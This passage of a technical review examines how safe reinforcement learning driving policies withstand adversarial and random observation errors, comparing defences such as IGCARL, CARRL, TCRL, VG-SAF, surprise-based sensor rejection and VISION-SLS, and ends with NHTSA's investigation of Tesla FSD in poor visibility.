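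Fan and colleagues also attacked other policies released by Liu and colleagues, which had undergone several kinds of protective training. The table gives the mean cost at a perturbation size of 0.10. The sensitivity penalty discourages a policy from changing its action distribution when its observation contains an error.

| Protective training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
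| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Errors chosen to raise reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Errors chosen to raise cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Sensitivity penalty | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Sensitivity penalty on errors chosen to raise cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

This nearly reverses the 2022 finding that adversarial training worked best and the sensitivity penalty left most policies unsafe. One likely reason is the size of the errors. If the released policies were trained at the sizes in the 2022 paper, the errors in the new test were twice as large as in training for the car and four times as large for the drone. The attacks also differed, and Fan and colleagues tested only one trained policy in each cell, so chance in training could account for some of the differences. The penalty also reduced clean reward on DroneRun from 1,137 to 553.

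### Do trained policies sit on the boundary?

One objection to the theory is that it describes optimal policies, and trained policies are not optimal. The 2022 results support this objection. In four of the six tasks, the policies had a clean cost of 1.32 or less, well below the limit of 5 they were allowed to reach.

They failed anyway, so the boundary argument does not fully explain their fragility. In the Run tasks, the definition of cost suggests a better explanation. A robot moving just below the speed limit has a cost of zero, but if it speeds up slightly, almost every step becomes a violation. On Car-Run, the policy had used little of its cost allowance but was already moving at almost the speed limit. The chosen errors raised its reward by only 11%, while its cost rose from 0.16 to 184 in episodes of about 200 steps.

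If the safety constraint counts only collisions, a car that passes a parked van with 10 centimetres to spare satisfies it as well as one that leaves a metre.

The objection weakens the claim that errors which raise reward must be dangerous. A policy that earns less than the best safe policy can gain reward without breaking the constraint. On Car-Run, errors raised the reward of one adversarially trained policy from 506 to 553 while its mean cost stayed at zero. That was still below the 561 that the original policy earned with almost no violations.

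### Does a stricter threshold help?

A designer could leave a margin by training with a lower cost limit than the real one. With a training limit of 1 and a real limit of 5, the cost could rise by 4 without exceeding the real limit. But in the 2022 tests, the more harmful of the two chosen errors raised the cost by about 20 to 184, so a margin of 4 would not have kept any of these policies within the limit. On Car-Run, the cost without errors was already 0.16, and no training limit could have reduced it much further.

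A margin in the physical quantity looks more promising. The designer could lower the speed limit used in training by 10%, or count passing within half a metre of another vehicle as a violation. Fan and colleagues have some evidence for this. CarRun policies trained with another algorithm, FOCOPS, drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less reward than the standard policy. They had no violations at perturbation sizes up to 0.10, and at 0.20 their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the standard policy. In the 2022 tests, FOCOPS earned 9% less than PPO-Lagrangian on Car-Run, and its cost under chosen errors was 27, compared with 184 for PPO-Lagrangian.

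These comparisons change both the algorithm and the speed, so they don't prove that slower driving caused the difference. They are consistent with the idea that caution explains part of SRPL-CPO's low cost under noise.

### How rare are harmful errors?

For some policies, chosen errors seem to be so unusual that a car would never meet them by accident. On the physical robot car, random errors never caused it to leave the track, while chosen errors of the same maximum size usually did. In the 2022 tests, random noise barely affected the two ant policies.

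But random noise alone pushed the other four policies well over their limit. In a smaller test by Fan and colleagues, random noise of size 0.10 raised the mean cost on DroneRun from 0 to 128.8. This was about twice the cost caused by the errors their search chose at that size, so the search had missed the worst case.

Fragility also depends on the training algorithm. Zhu and colleagues tested teams of six agents that jointly controlled a simulated hand, with errors of up to 0.06 in the observations of three agents. With an algorithm called MACPO, the mean cost was 66.1 without errors, 128.8 with random noise and 129.8 with the most harmful deliberately chosen errors. With MAPPO-Lagrangian, it was 0 without errors, 0 with random noise and 21.4 with chosen errors. Random noise raised MACPO's cost almost as much as the chosen errors did, but it did not reveal MAPPO-Lagrangian's vulnerability.

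Real faults such as a dirty lens often fall between adversarial noise and independent noise. No one chooses them to do harm, but they don't cancel out as independent noise does.

### Why SRPL can still help under Gaussian noise

The finding that SRPL kept costs low under Gaussian lidar noise is consistent with this, because a policy can tolerate random noise well and still fail under deliberately chosen errors. When Liu and colleagues trained Car-Run policies with random noise, the mean cost under random noise fell from 16.66 to 1.00, but chosen errors still raised it to 184. On Car-Circle, the cost under random noise fell from 29.56 to 2.14, but errors chosen to raise reward still produced a cost of 95.

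The boundary argument applies to SRPL as it does to any other safe reinforcement learning method. Because the steps-to-cost prediction adds no information to the observation, the best safe policy with SRPL also has a cost of exactly κ if the driving task is tempting and the argument's other conditions hold. SRPL may still change how quickly a trained policy's cost rises as its readings get noisier. The theory does not predict this rate, and the bounds are too loose to limit it usefully.

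Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested only Gaussian noise, so it is unknown how SRPL would respond to errors chosen by an adversary. Its steps-to-cost prediction might keep the policy cautious when individual readings are misleading. But an adversary might also exploit that prediction, since an error that made the model predict many safe steps ahead could remove the policy's caution when the car is in danger.

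## Training policies on perturbed observations

SRPL's policies are trained on clean observations, so any protection they gain against noise is a side effect. Other methods add errors to the observations during training. Lambertenghi and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a real car's network on altered images. In reinforcement learning, the two basic approaches are to penalise the policy when an error changes its action and to train it against an adversary that learns which errors do the most harm. Recent driving methods combine these approaches with safety constraints.

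### Penalising changes in action

The bound that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 limits a policy's lost reward by the largest change an error can make to its action distribution. The same paper turned this into a training method by adding a penalty for that change. For a policy that draws a single action from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(s) and fixed standard deviation σ, the penalty is

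½ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of [ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) / σ ]²

where the sum runs over the states visited in training. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the mean steering command is 0.2. If the worst permitted error moves the command to 0.25, that state adds 0.125 to the penalty. If it moves the command to 0.5, the state adds 4.5.

A gradient search for the worst error gets stuck if it starts from the true observation, because the gradient there is zero. Zhang and colleagues either added random noise to the search or calculated an upper limit on how much the action could change anywhere in B(s). Training that lowers this limit is guaranteed to restrict the change, even if no search finds the worst error.

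They tested the penalty on simulated walking robots with no safety constraint, using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the strongest of five attacks cut the ordinary policy's reward from 3,168 to 733. With the penalty and the noisy search, reward fell from 3,523 to 1,403. On a humanoid robot, the policy trained with the penalty earned 6,074 under attack, compared with 884 for the ordinary policy, and it also earned more when there was no attack.

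A cruder form of adversarial training failed badly in the same tests. When an attack altered half of the training steps, Hopper's clean reward dropped to 174. That attack was designed to find the observation with the lowest estimated value, which doesn't necessarily cause the worst action. For example, a driving policy shown a road that looks dangerous may drive carefully.

### Learning the adversary

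*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a stronger adversary. If the policy stays fixed, choosing errors in its observations is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the adversary's action is the observation it shows the policy and its reward is the negative of the policy's. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train the adversary, without access to the policy's internal workings. A simulated ant robot still received a reward of 268 under the strongest earlier attack, but the learned adversary made it walk backwards, for a reward of −872.

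The ATLA training method alternates between improving the adversary and improving the policy, keeping the other fixed each time. While the policy is being trained, it faces a partially observable problem. Some versions therefore used a network with memory, since comparing the current reading with earlier ones can reveal that it doesn't fit.

The table gives clean reward, then the lowest reward under six kinds of attack. For each method, the researchers trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness.

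| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 → 636 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 5,687 → −872 | 7,117 → −660 |
| Penalty | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 3,632 → 3,028 |
| Learned adversary | 2,559 → 976 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,417 → 2,170 |
| Adversary and memory | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,766 → 2,485 |
| Adversary, memory and penalty | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 5,359 → 3,765 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

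Without memory, the penalty protected policies better than the learned adversary on all four robots, although the paper's text states the opposite for Hopper and Walker2d. Combining memory, the penalty and the adversary worked best on every robot. No version had memory and the penalty without the adversary, so the table doesn't isolate the adversary's contribution to the combination.

The penalty alone halved HalfCheetah's clean reward, while the penalty and adversary together reduced it by only 13%. On Hopper, the strongest penalty setting cut clean reward to 1,436 and still gave less protection than ATLA.

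One reason is that a policy can be fragile even if its network responds smoothly. The paper shows this in a grid world where the policy is a table, with no network. An adversary that shifts the agent's apparent position by one square can send it into a trap repeatedly. The agent needs a different route, and requiring it to act similarly on similar observations does not give it one.

All of these figures measure reward. Liu and colleagues found that observation errors chosen to lower reward can leave a safe policy's cost (the measure of its safety violations) unchanged, so training a driving policy requires an adversary with a different goal.

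### IGCARL: an adversary that seeks collisions

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes such an adversary as part of a method called IGCARL. The car's reward at each step is its speed divided by the maximum of 15 m/s, minus 1 for a collision. An adversary that only tried to lower this reward could succeed by slowing the car. Cutting its speed from 13 m/s to 6 m/s for three steps lowers its total reward by 1.4, which is more than the collision penalty. IGCARL's adversary earns 1 for a collision and nothing otherwise. This makes the contest "general-sum", meaning that one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

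At each step, the adversary picks a target acceleration for the car. A 50-step gradient search then looks for the observation error that brings the car's choice closest to that target, changing each number in the observation by at most ε. The adversary learns over whole drives, so it can use a series of small errors to set up a later crash. A 2022 survey by Xu and colleagues describes an earlier method, PA-AD, that also separates choosing a harmful action from searching for an observation that causes it.

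The car's policy π maximises its reward under two constraints:

collision risk: E[ min( Q₁(o, a), Q₂(o, a) ) ] ≤ κ₁

consistency: E[ ‖π(o) − π(o′)‖² ] ≤ κ₂

Here o is the clean observation, o′ is the perturbed one, and a is the action the policy takes given o. Q₁ and Q₂ are the adversary's own two estimates of future collisions. Both thresholds are 0.01, and training enforces them with adjustable weights, much as PPO-Lagrangian does.

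The collision-risk constraint is meant to keep the policy safe when nobody is attacking it. It uses the lower, and so less cautious, of the two risk estimates. Its threshold doesn't correspond to a 1% chance of a crash, because the adversary's training adds a bonus for varied actions to the same estimates.

The consistency constraint limits an average, so it allows a few large changes if most are small. Fan and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 5, which they consider an acceptable change. The squared difference is 1, a hundred times the threshold if the constraint uses the same units.

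The method was tested in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on a left turn across oncoming traffic. The observation contains the car's speed and heading, plus the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. The policy controls acceleration only. The table gives the percentage of 200 test drives in which the car reached the target lane without a collision.

| Method | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
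|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 41.3 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| SAC | 100 | 99.2 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| TD3 | 74.4 | 57.0 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 100 | 98.5 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| FNI | 100 | 90.4 | 50.3 | 7.0 |
| DARRL | 98.5 | 97.4 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| IGCARL | 100 | 96.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |

PPO, SAC and TD3 are ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. SAC-Lagrangian and FNI are safe reinforcement learning methods, and DARRL is an earlier adversarial method whose adversary plans only one step at a time.

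According to the abstract, IGCARL improves the success rate by "at least 27.9%". This is a relative improvement at ε = 0.05, where the gain over DARRL is 19 percentage points. At ε = 0.01, three of the baselines did better than IGCARL.

IGCARL and DARRL also did better at 0.05 than at 0.03, which is suspicious. Every perturbation allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05, so a perfect adversary would do at least as much harm to the same policy at 0.05. Unless the policies differed between the two columns, the attack at 0.05 missed harmful perturbations that the attack at 0.03 found.

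IGCARL lost little performance on clean observations. When not under attack, it completed every drive and averaged 12.57 m/s, compared with 13.12 m/s for SAC-Lagrangian. DARRL averaged 12.78 m/s, so slower driving probably explains little of IGCARL's advantage over DARRL.

Another test used random errors of size 0.05, which are closer to ordinary sensor noise. IGCARL's action never changed by more than 0.15, while DARRL's sometimes changed by more than 0.2. The paper gives no collision rates for this test, so it doesn't show whether IGCARL's steadier actions made its driving safer.

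### CARRL: an adversary with five attacks

An adversary that interferes at every step gives the policy almost no clean experience. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group, limits the adversary to five attacks in a drive of up to 30 steps. Its method, CARRL, trains the adversary to decide when to attack and which acceleration to aim for. The adversary again earns a reward only for collisions, so it learns to save its attacks for dangerous moments.

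With so few attacks, only about a sixth of the steps in a full-length drive contain an error. CARRL stores attacked and clean steps separately and draws half of each training batch from each store. It also imposes a consistency constraint, but only on attacked steps:

E[ KL( π(· | s) ‖ π(· | s̃) ) ] ≤ 0.1

where s̃ is the perturbed observation and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation, a divergence of 0.1 means that their centres are about 0.45 standard deviations apart. CARRL has no separate limit on collision risk, though each collision still subtracts 1 from the reward.

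The tests used the same left turn in SUMO, and each observation consisted of 26 numbers. Wei and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and tested each policy on 500 drives.

| Method | Clean speed (m/s) | Success, no attack (%) | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.97 | 100 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| SAC | 12.81 | 89.2 | 43.0 | 12.8 | 9.2 |
| TD3 | 12.76 | 87.3 | 42.3 | 17.5 | 10.5 |
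| SAC-Lagrangian | 12.68 | 96.3 | 68.0 | 48.2 | 38.7 |
| FNI | 12.62 | 100 | 43.7 | 23.3 | 12.7 |
| DARRL | 12.73 | 81.7 | 48.2 | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| CARRL | 10.98 | 100 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 61.3 |

Five well-timed observation errors of the smallest size made PPO crash in 82% of drives, while CARRL crashed in 3.7%. CARRL's collision rate rose to 38.7% at ε = 0.07.

Without attacks, CARRL also drove 15% more slowly than PPO. Wei and colleagues describe the lower speed as a reasonable trade for safety. But the lower speed could instead explain the result, as it could for SRPL-CPO. Comparing CARRL with a baseline trained to drive at 11 m/s would test this.

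To test whether the limit on attacks matters, Wei and colleagues trained a variant whose adversary could attack at every step. The variant did worse than CARRL both on clean drives and under the limited attack. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a policy without enough clean experience adapts to the perturbations instead of learning to drive.

Under constant attack, the comparison is less clear. CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower than the variant's, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower, so more of its drives must have ended with the car neither crashed nor across the junction. Some of CARRL's extra safety therefore came from failing to finish the turn.

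A test limited to five attacks represents brief faults such as dropped frames. Fog or a dirty lens affects every reading for minutes, so the constant attack matches those faults more closely, and CARRL's advantage is smaller under that attack.

CARRL and IGCARL can't be ranked from these tables. Wei and colleagues did not include IGCARL as a baseline, and the results for shared baselines differ widely between the papers. SAC-Lagrangian succeeded in 48.2% of drives at ε = 0.05 in Wei and colleagues' tests, but in 4.8% against IGCARL's adversary.

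### TCRL: errors linked over time

Real sensor errors often persist or drift, and Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, model an adversary whose errors do too. If pₜ is the error at step t, the adversary must satisfy

‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ ε̄ₜ, where ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖

The error can't jump suddenly at first, but the permitted change grows with every step, and the limit may eventually have no effect. Suppose no error can exceed 0.05 in either direction, α is 0.1, and ε̄ starts at 0.01. An adversary that keeps its error at the maximum raises the permitted change by 0.005 per step. After 18 steps it can change its error by 0.10, enough to go from −0.05 to 0.05 in one step, so the rule no longer restricts it.

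TCRL's defence trains the policy against every permitted error rather than against a particular adversary. For each state, it calculates the range of actions that these errors could make the policy take. A network then estimates future cost as if the policy always took the highest-cost action in that range, and training keeps this worst-case estimate below the safety threshold. (One formula in the paper uses the lowest-cost action instead, presumably by mistake.) Two further constraints limit how strongly rewards correlate over time and how quickly their distribution changes. They are supposed to stop an attacker from learning the reward pattern.

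The tests used Circle and Run tasks, like those of Liu and colleagues, in Bullet-Safety-Gym, a robot simulator with no traffic. Xu and colleagues do not clearly state the perturbation size. The baselines were three versions of PPO-Lagrangian: one with no protective training, one trained with random noise, and one trained adversarially on errors chosen to raise cost. The table gives mean cost over ten seeds for three of the four methods. In it, "linked" is the attack with linked errors, and "cost" is an attack that raises cost without linking the errors.

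| Task | Unprotected, linked | Adversarial training, cost | Adversarial training, linked | TCRL, cost | TCRL, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 8.6 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 4.6 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In the two ball tasks, policies overfit to the training adversary. Policies trained on cost-raising errors handled those errors fairly well, but their cost rose three- to sixfold under linked errors. The car tasks show no such effect.

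TCRL had the lowest cost in every task under the linked attack, but the higher cost of the two defences under the cost-raising attack. The linked attack, which the paper calls the worst case, was therefore not the worst case for TCRL. It was designed to lower reward as well as raise cost, but it seems to have failed to lower TCRL's reward on Car-Run, which rose from 760 without an attack to 900 with one.

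With clean observations, TCRL had no violations in any task, and its reward was 7% to 17% lower than the unprotected policy's.

### Safety constraint or consistent actions?

TCRL is the only one of the three methods from 2025 and 2026 with a numerical test of its constraints. Xu and colleagues removed the worst-case cost constraint, then separately removed the two reward constraints, and repeated the linked attack.

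| Task | Cost, full TCRL | Cost without worst-case cost constraint | Cost without reward constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 3.8 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| Ball-Run | 1.6 | 27.6 | 2.7 |
| Car-Circle | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 20.5 | 0.0 |

The safety constraint accounted for most of the low cost. The reward constraints mainly preserved reward, which fell by 8% to 29% without them.

TCRL does not explicitly require consistent actions, so such a requirement isn't necessary for robustness. Its safety constraint probably encourages consistency indirectly, though. If observation errors can lead a policy to many different actions, the worst-case estimate has to cover them all, and one of them is likely to be dangerous. The constraint thus discourages only dangerous changes in action.

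The evidence from IGCARL is much weaker. Fan and colleagues illustrate each constraint with pictures of a single left turn. Without the collision-risk constraint, the car accelerates into another vehicle. Without the consistency constraint, it brakes but then accelerates too soon. The pictures show what each constraint is for, but not how many collisions it prevents. According to the paper, DARRL also already limits how much attacks change the policy, so IGCARL's lead over DARRL may come from other parts of IGCARL, including the adversary that plans ahead.

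CARRL did well with a consistency constraint and no explicit cost limit. Wei and colleagues did not test it without the consistency constraint, so the gain could also come from the adversary, the balanced batches or the lower speed.

Safety constraints and local smoothness can each fail without adversarial training. SAC-Lagrangian, which has a safety constraint, succeeded in fewer than 5% of drives against IGCARL's adversary at ε = 0.05. Fan and colleagues also measured how far small errors moved each baseline's action at five sample observations. TD3's action moved the least, yet it succeeded in only 5.3% of drives. They conclude that local smoothness does not guarantee robustness.

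The most promising approach seems to be training the policy to keep its actions steady under the observation errors that raise cost. In the 2026 attacks on safe controllers described earlier, policies trained this way had the lowest cost in all three tasks. A proper test for driving would be to train the same policy four times against the same adversary, with neither constraint, each alone, and both, and compare the results at equal speed.

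These studies show that policies can become less sensitive to harmful errors, which is encouraging for SRPL. However, the policies did so because training exposed them to errors or penalised the errors' effects, and SRPL does neither.

### Short observations

The IGCARL and CARRL policies learned from about two dozen numbers describing vehicles the simulator had already detected, and they never had to steer. If the distances are scaled by CARRL's 200-metre detection range, an ε of 0.05 allows an error of 10 metres in each distance. An error that large is serious, but it can't make a nearby vehicle disappear as fog can.

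Some evidence suggests that the action penalty works with images. Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied a version of it to Atari video games, allowing an attacker to change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. In Pong, the attack reduced an ordinary policy's score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible, while the policy trained with the penalty still scored 21. In RoadRunner, the penalty preserved about 60% of the score. However, these games have only a handful of possible actions and far simpler images than a street, and rain or glare alters an image much more than a one-level change in brightness does.

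### Altered traffic is a different kind of training

Some researchers use "perturbation" for changes to the traffic itself. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to pick the road users that matter most to the current policy and change their speeds and when they appear. The network can also change the car's starting state. It learns to make each scene more threatening than the original, measured by factors such as time to collision and distance to the road edge. After about 4 million kilometres of simulated driving, the policy scored 96.7% on the no-collision measure in the harder stage of a NAVSIM test.

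This method changes the true state, and the policy observes the new state correctly. If Hu and colleagues' network makes a van cut in closer, the policy should learn to brake. But if an adversary only makes the van look closer, braking hard may cause a crash.

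## Representations that estimate how reliable the sensors are

A reliability estimate is a driving system's own estimate of how far it can trust its sensor data. The system needs some indication of whether its sensors are working to distinguish a van that has cut in from one that only looks closer because of a sensor error. A reliability estimate differs from a prediction of danger because sensors can work perfectly on a dangerous road and fail on an empty one.

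### A blinded camera and an apparently empty road

Suppose low sun turns a car's camera image white, hiding a lorry 60 metres ahead. A steps-to-cost model trained on clean images has learned that collisions rarely follow a view without vehicles, so it may well predict a long stretch of safe driving. An accurate reliability estimate would be low, because the image lacks the lane edges and road texture that a working camera would show.

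An apparently empty view can mean very different levels of risk, depending on whether the camera is working. Suppose a stopped vehicle blocks the road in 1% of approaches, and a working camera misses it 1% of the time. When a working camera shows no vehicle, the chance that the road is blocked is about 1 in 10,000. That chance stays at 1 in 100 if the camera is blind, because its empty view is not evidence of a clear road.

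A danger predictor could learn something about sensor reliability if its training data included drives with a blinded camera, because white images would then come before collisions more often and the labels would reflect that. SRPL's training data includes no such drives.

The three methods below respond to bad data by adjusting how much influence the data has or how large a safety margin the controller keeps. Unlike test-time adaptation, they do not change the network during the drive.

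### Weighting camera and lidar by their estimated reliability

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, from August 2026, describes a system called VG-SAF that estimates reliability separately for each part of the camera image and lidar scan. It works as follows:

1. During training, software damages the data with one of eight camera faults or five lidar faults. It records the damage to each cell as M, from 0 (intact) to 1 (destroyed).
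2. A network for each sensor learns ordinary perception tasks, such as finding the road and other vehicles, and also outputs an uncertainty V for each cell. The target for a damaged cell is its clean uncertainty multiplied by exp(αM).
3. A local gate multiplies the features in each cell by exp(−ηV), where η is a learned positive number.
4. The system compares the two sensors and gives each an overall weight between 0.15 and 0.85. The two weights add up to 1.
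5. The planner outputs four waypoints and a single uncertainty for the whole path.

When α is 3, the target uncertainty for a destroyed cell is about 20 times its clean value. If η were 0.2, raising V from 1 to 20 would cut the share of the signal that passes the gate from 82% to 2%. The gate can therefore suppress the signal from a muddy corner of the image without suppressing the rest.

The table gives mean driving scores from the closed-loop test, which used 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. TransFuser combines the same two sensors without a reliability estimate.

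| Damaged sensor | Damaged sensor alone | Both sensors, equal weights | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 18.4 | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 16.8 | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | – | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

With equal weights, adding a clean sensor to a damaged one brought no benefit. VG-SAF scored 8.5 to 13.7 points more than TransFuser. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 7 points over three runs, so none of the three gaps is significant by itself in a t-test on the published figures, although VG-SAF scored higher in all three. The comparison has no condition with clean sensors, so it doesn't show how much the faults lowered either system's score. VG-SAF was still far from safe, with an infraction score of about 0.5, which is the penalty for hitting one pedestrian.

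Another test measured how much the gates and sensor weights contribute. With about half of both inputs masked, the median waypoint error was roughly 1.3 metres without either, 0.4 metres with the sensor weights and 0.3 metres with both. These differences probably overstate their value. On clean data, the gates and weights scale the camera features to about 0.50 of their original size and the lidar features to 0.25, so removing them doubles one input to the planner and quadruples the other. Unless the researchers retrained the planner for each version, some of the error comes from that change in scale. This would fit the error curves, which stayed well apart even at low severities, where there is little damage to discount.

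The sensor weights responded only weakly to camera failure. When the camera signal failed completely, its estimated uncertainty rose to 37.5 times the clean level, but its overall weight fell by only 0.11, compared with a drop of 0.47 in the lidar's weight when the lidar failed completely. When the researchers damaged both sensors together, the planner's average reliance on the camera increased, because the weights measure only relative reliability and the lidar appeared less reliable.

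The path uncertainty from step 5 could show when both sensors are bad. The paper suggests passing it to a separate safety controller. For complete failures, it recommends a sensor-health signal or a fallback policy, because no reliable cells remain for the gates to use. It also acknowledges that all its results come from simulation. Real faults may look different, and one simulated fault, a colour shift, barely changed the uncertainty.

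### Rejecting surprising sensor data

VG-SAF needs examples of damaged data to learn what damage looks like. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, avoid this by using a world model, a network that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. Before each new observation x arrives, the model has a summary h of the past and a distribution p over possible descriptions z of the present. After the observation, it has an updated distribution q. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

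surprise = KL( q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) )

Surprise is zero if the observation changes nothing and large if the observation contradicts the prediction. In tests, average surprise grew with the amount of injected noise.

When a car has several sensors, the software ranks them by the surprise calculated from each one alone. It then removes them one at a time, starting with the most surprising, and keeps the combination with the lowest surprise. With seven sensors, this takes about 14 calculations instead of the 127 needed to check every combination. The agent can drive with sensors missing because it was trained with a random selection of them hidden at each step.

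Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this method in CARLA and in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. In Safety Gymnasium, where the robots had three camera views, the method consistently earned the most reward when views failed. Its ratio of reward to cost was also competitive, but an agent can have a good ratio and still be unsafe, because doubling both reward and cost leaves the ratio unchanged.

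In CARLA, the agent had to handle a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road, with up to five sensors failed. As more sensors failed, the ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below, while the new method's score declined only mildly. These scores are rewards, not collision rates. Delayed images lowered every method's score, probably because an old image still looks like a normal road.

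At least one sensor always stayed intact. Several of the CARLA "sensors" are top-down maps that the simulator draws from its own data, including one with all the available information about the scene. A car that had lost five sensors might therefore still have had a perfect map of nearby traffic, which no real car has.

A second version of the method works with one sensor. It rejects an image if the world model's reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above the average for clean data. The policy then acts on the world model's prediction until an acceptable image arrives. Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried two other ways of deciding which images to reject: a classifier trained to recognise Gaussian noise, and the surprise measure. With 75% of the images corrupted on the four-lane road, the classifier's mean score was 572 under Gaussian noise but −578 under glare, while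 the surprise measure scored 242 and 100. The scores varied a lot between runs, but it is plausible that a detector trained on one fault can work well for that fault and fail on another.

However, real dangers are surprising too. If a child runs out from behind a parked van and only one camera captures her, its data contradicts the world model's prediction, so the combination with the lowest surprise may leave that camera out. The driving tests added sensor faults but not sudden hazards, so they don't measure how often the method would reject a correct warning.

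### Giving the controller a bound on perception error

A controller can also leave enough room for its sensors to be wrong. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, reduce each camera image to a few numbers ŷ using a large pre-trained vision network. They train this step so that ŷ is close to a simple linear function Cx of the vehicle's true state x, then fit a bound b(x) on the remaining error:

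|ŷ − Cx| ≤ b(x)

The error bound is fitted to calibration data in which the true state is known. A technique called system level synthesis then calculates how any error within that bound could affect the vehicle's later movements. The controller chooses a path and a rule for correcting deviations from it, so that the vehicle obeys its constraints even in the worst case. For example, if a parked car is 2 metres to the side and errors within the bound could push the vehicle 0.6 metres off its path, the planned path can move at most 1.4 metres towards the car.

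Because the bound can vary by location, the controller can also choose a route where perception is better. In a simulated car park with an overhead camera, Leeman and colleagues covered the middle of the view with a nearly opaque patch. Their controller drove around the hidden area, while one that assumed perfect perception spent longer inside it.

In simulated driving with a small-scale car, VISION-SLS was safe in 100% of runs, compared with 93% for an earlier method based on conformal prediction, a statistical way of setting error bounds. The input was 64 lidar readings, not camera images. The 93% figure comes from the earlier paper, so differences in setup may explain some of the gap.

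In the car park, where the input was images, the car violated a constraint in 1.6% of 750 runs, or about 12. With the controller that assumed perfect perception, it did so in 6.5%.

Violations are possible because the guarantee assumes that perception errors stay within b(x), that disturbances to the vehicle's motion stay within known limits, and that the model of that motion is accurate to within a known bound. The perception bound comes from samples and does not cover every case. It covered 91.4% of 500 test states when fitted to 50 calibration points, and 99% when fitted to 500. If errors at different steps were independent, 99% coverage would mean that about 26% of 30-step drives exceed the bound at least once. Most of those drives would still end safely, because a single large error rarely uses up the whole margin.

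For a car in bad weather, the main limitation is that the error bound b(x) depends on the vehicle's position, not on the current image. If the lens fogs up after calibration, the errors grow but the bound stays the same. Leeman and colleagues say that the bound is most reliable near its calibration data and needs recalibrating for a new environment. They leave total occlusion to future work. The method also uses the camera to locate the vehicle among obstacles already in the plan, so a correct bound on the location error does not protect against hitting a pedestrian who isn't in the plan.

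Of the three methods, only VISION-SLS offers a guarantee, but unlike VG-SAF and the surprise measure, it can't respond to a new fault.

### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) already includes a form of reliability estimate. The company introduced a "degradation detection system" in mid-2021, when it began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. The system is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and alert the driver, who must supervise FSD at all times.

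NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. At the time, it estimated that 2,410,002 vehicles were involved and described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. By then, the alleged defect was a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

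NHTSA found that in the nine crashes, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes with missing or late warnings, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that six additional crashes are under examination. These cars apparently had the blinded-camera problem, in which the system detects neither the obstacle nor the evidence of a fault.

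Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but not that it would have prevented them. The update would probably not have changed the other six.

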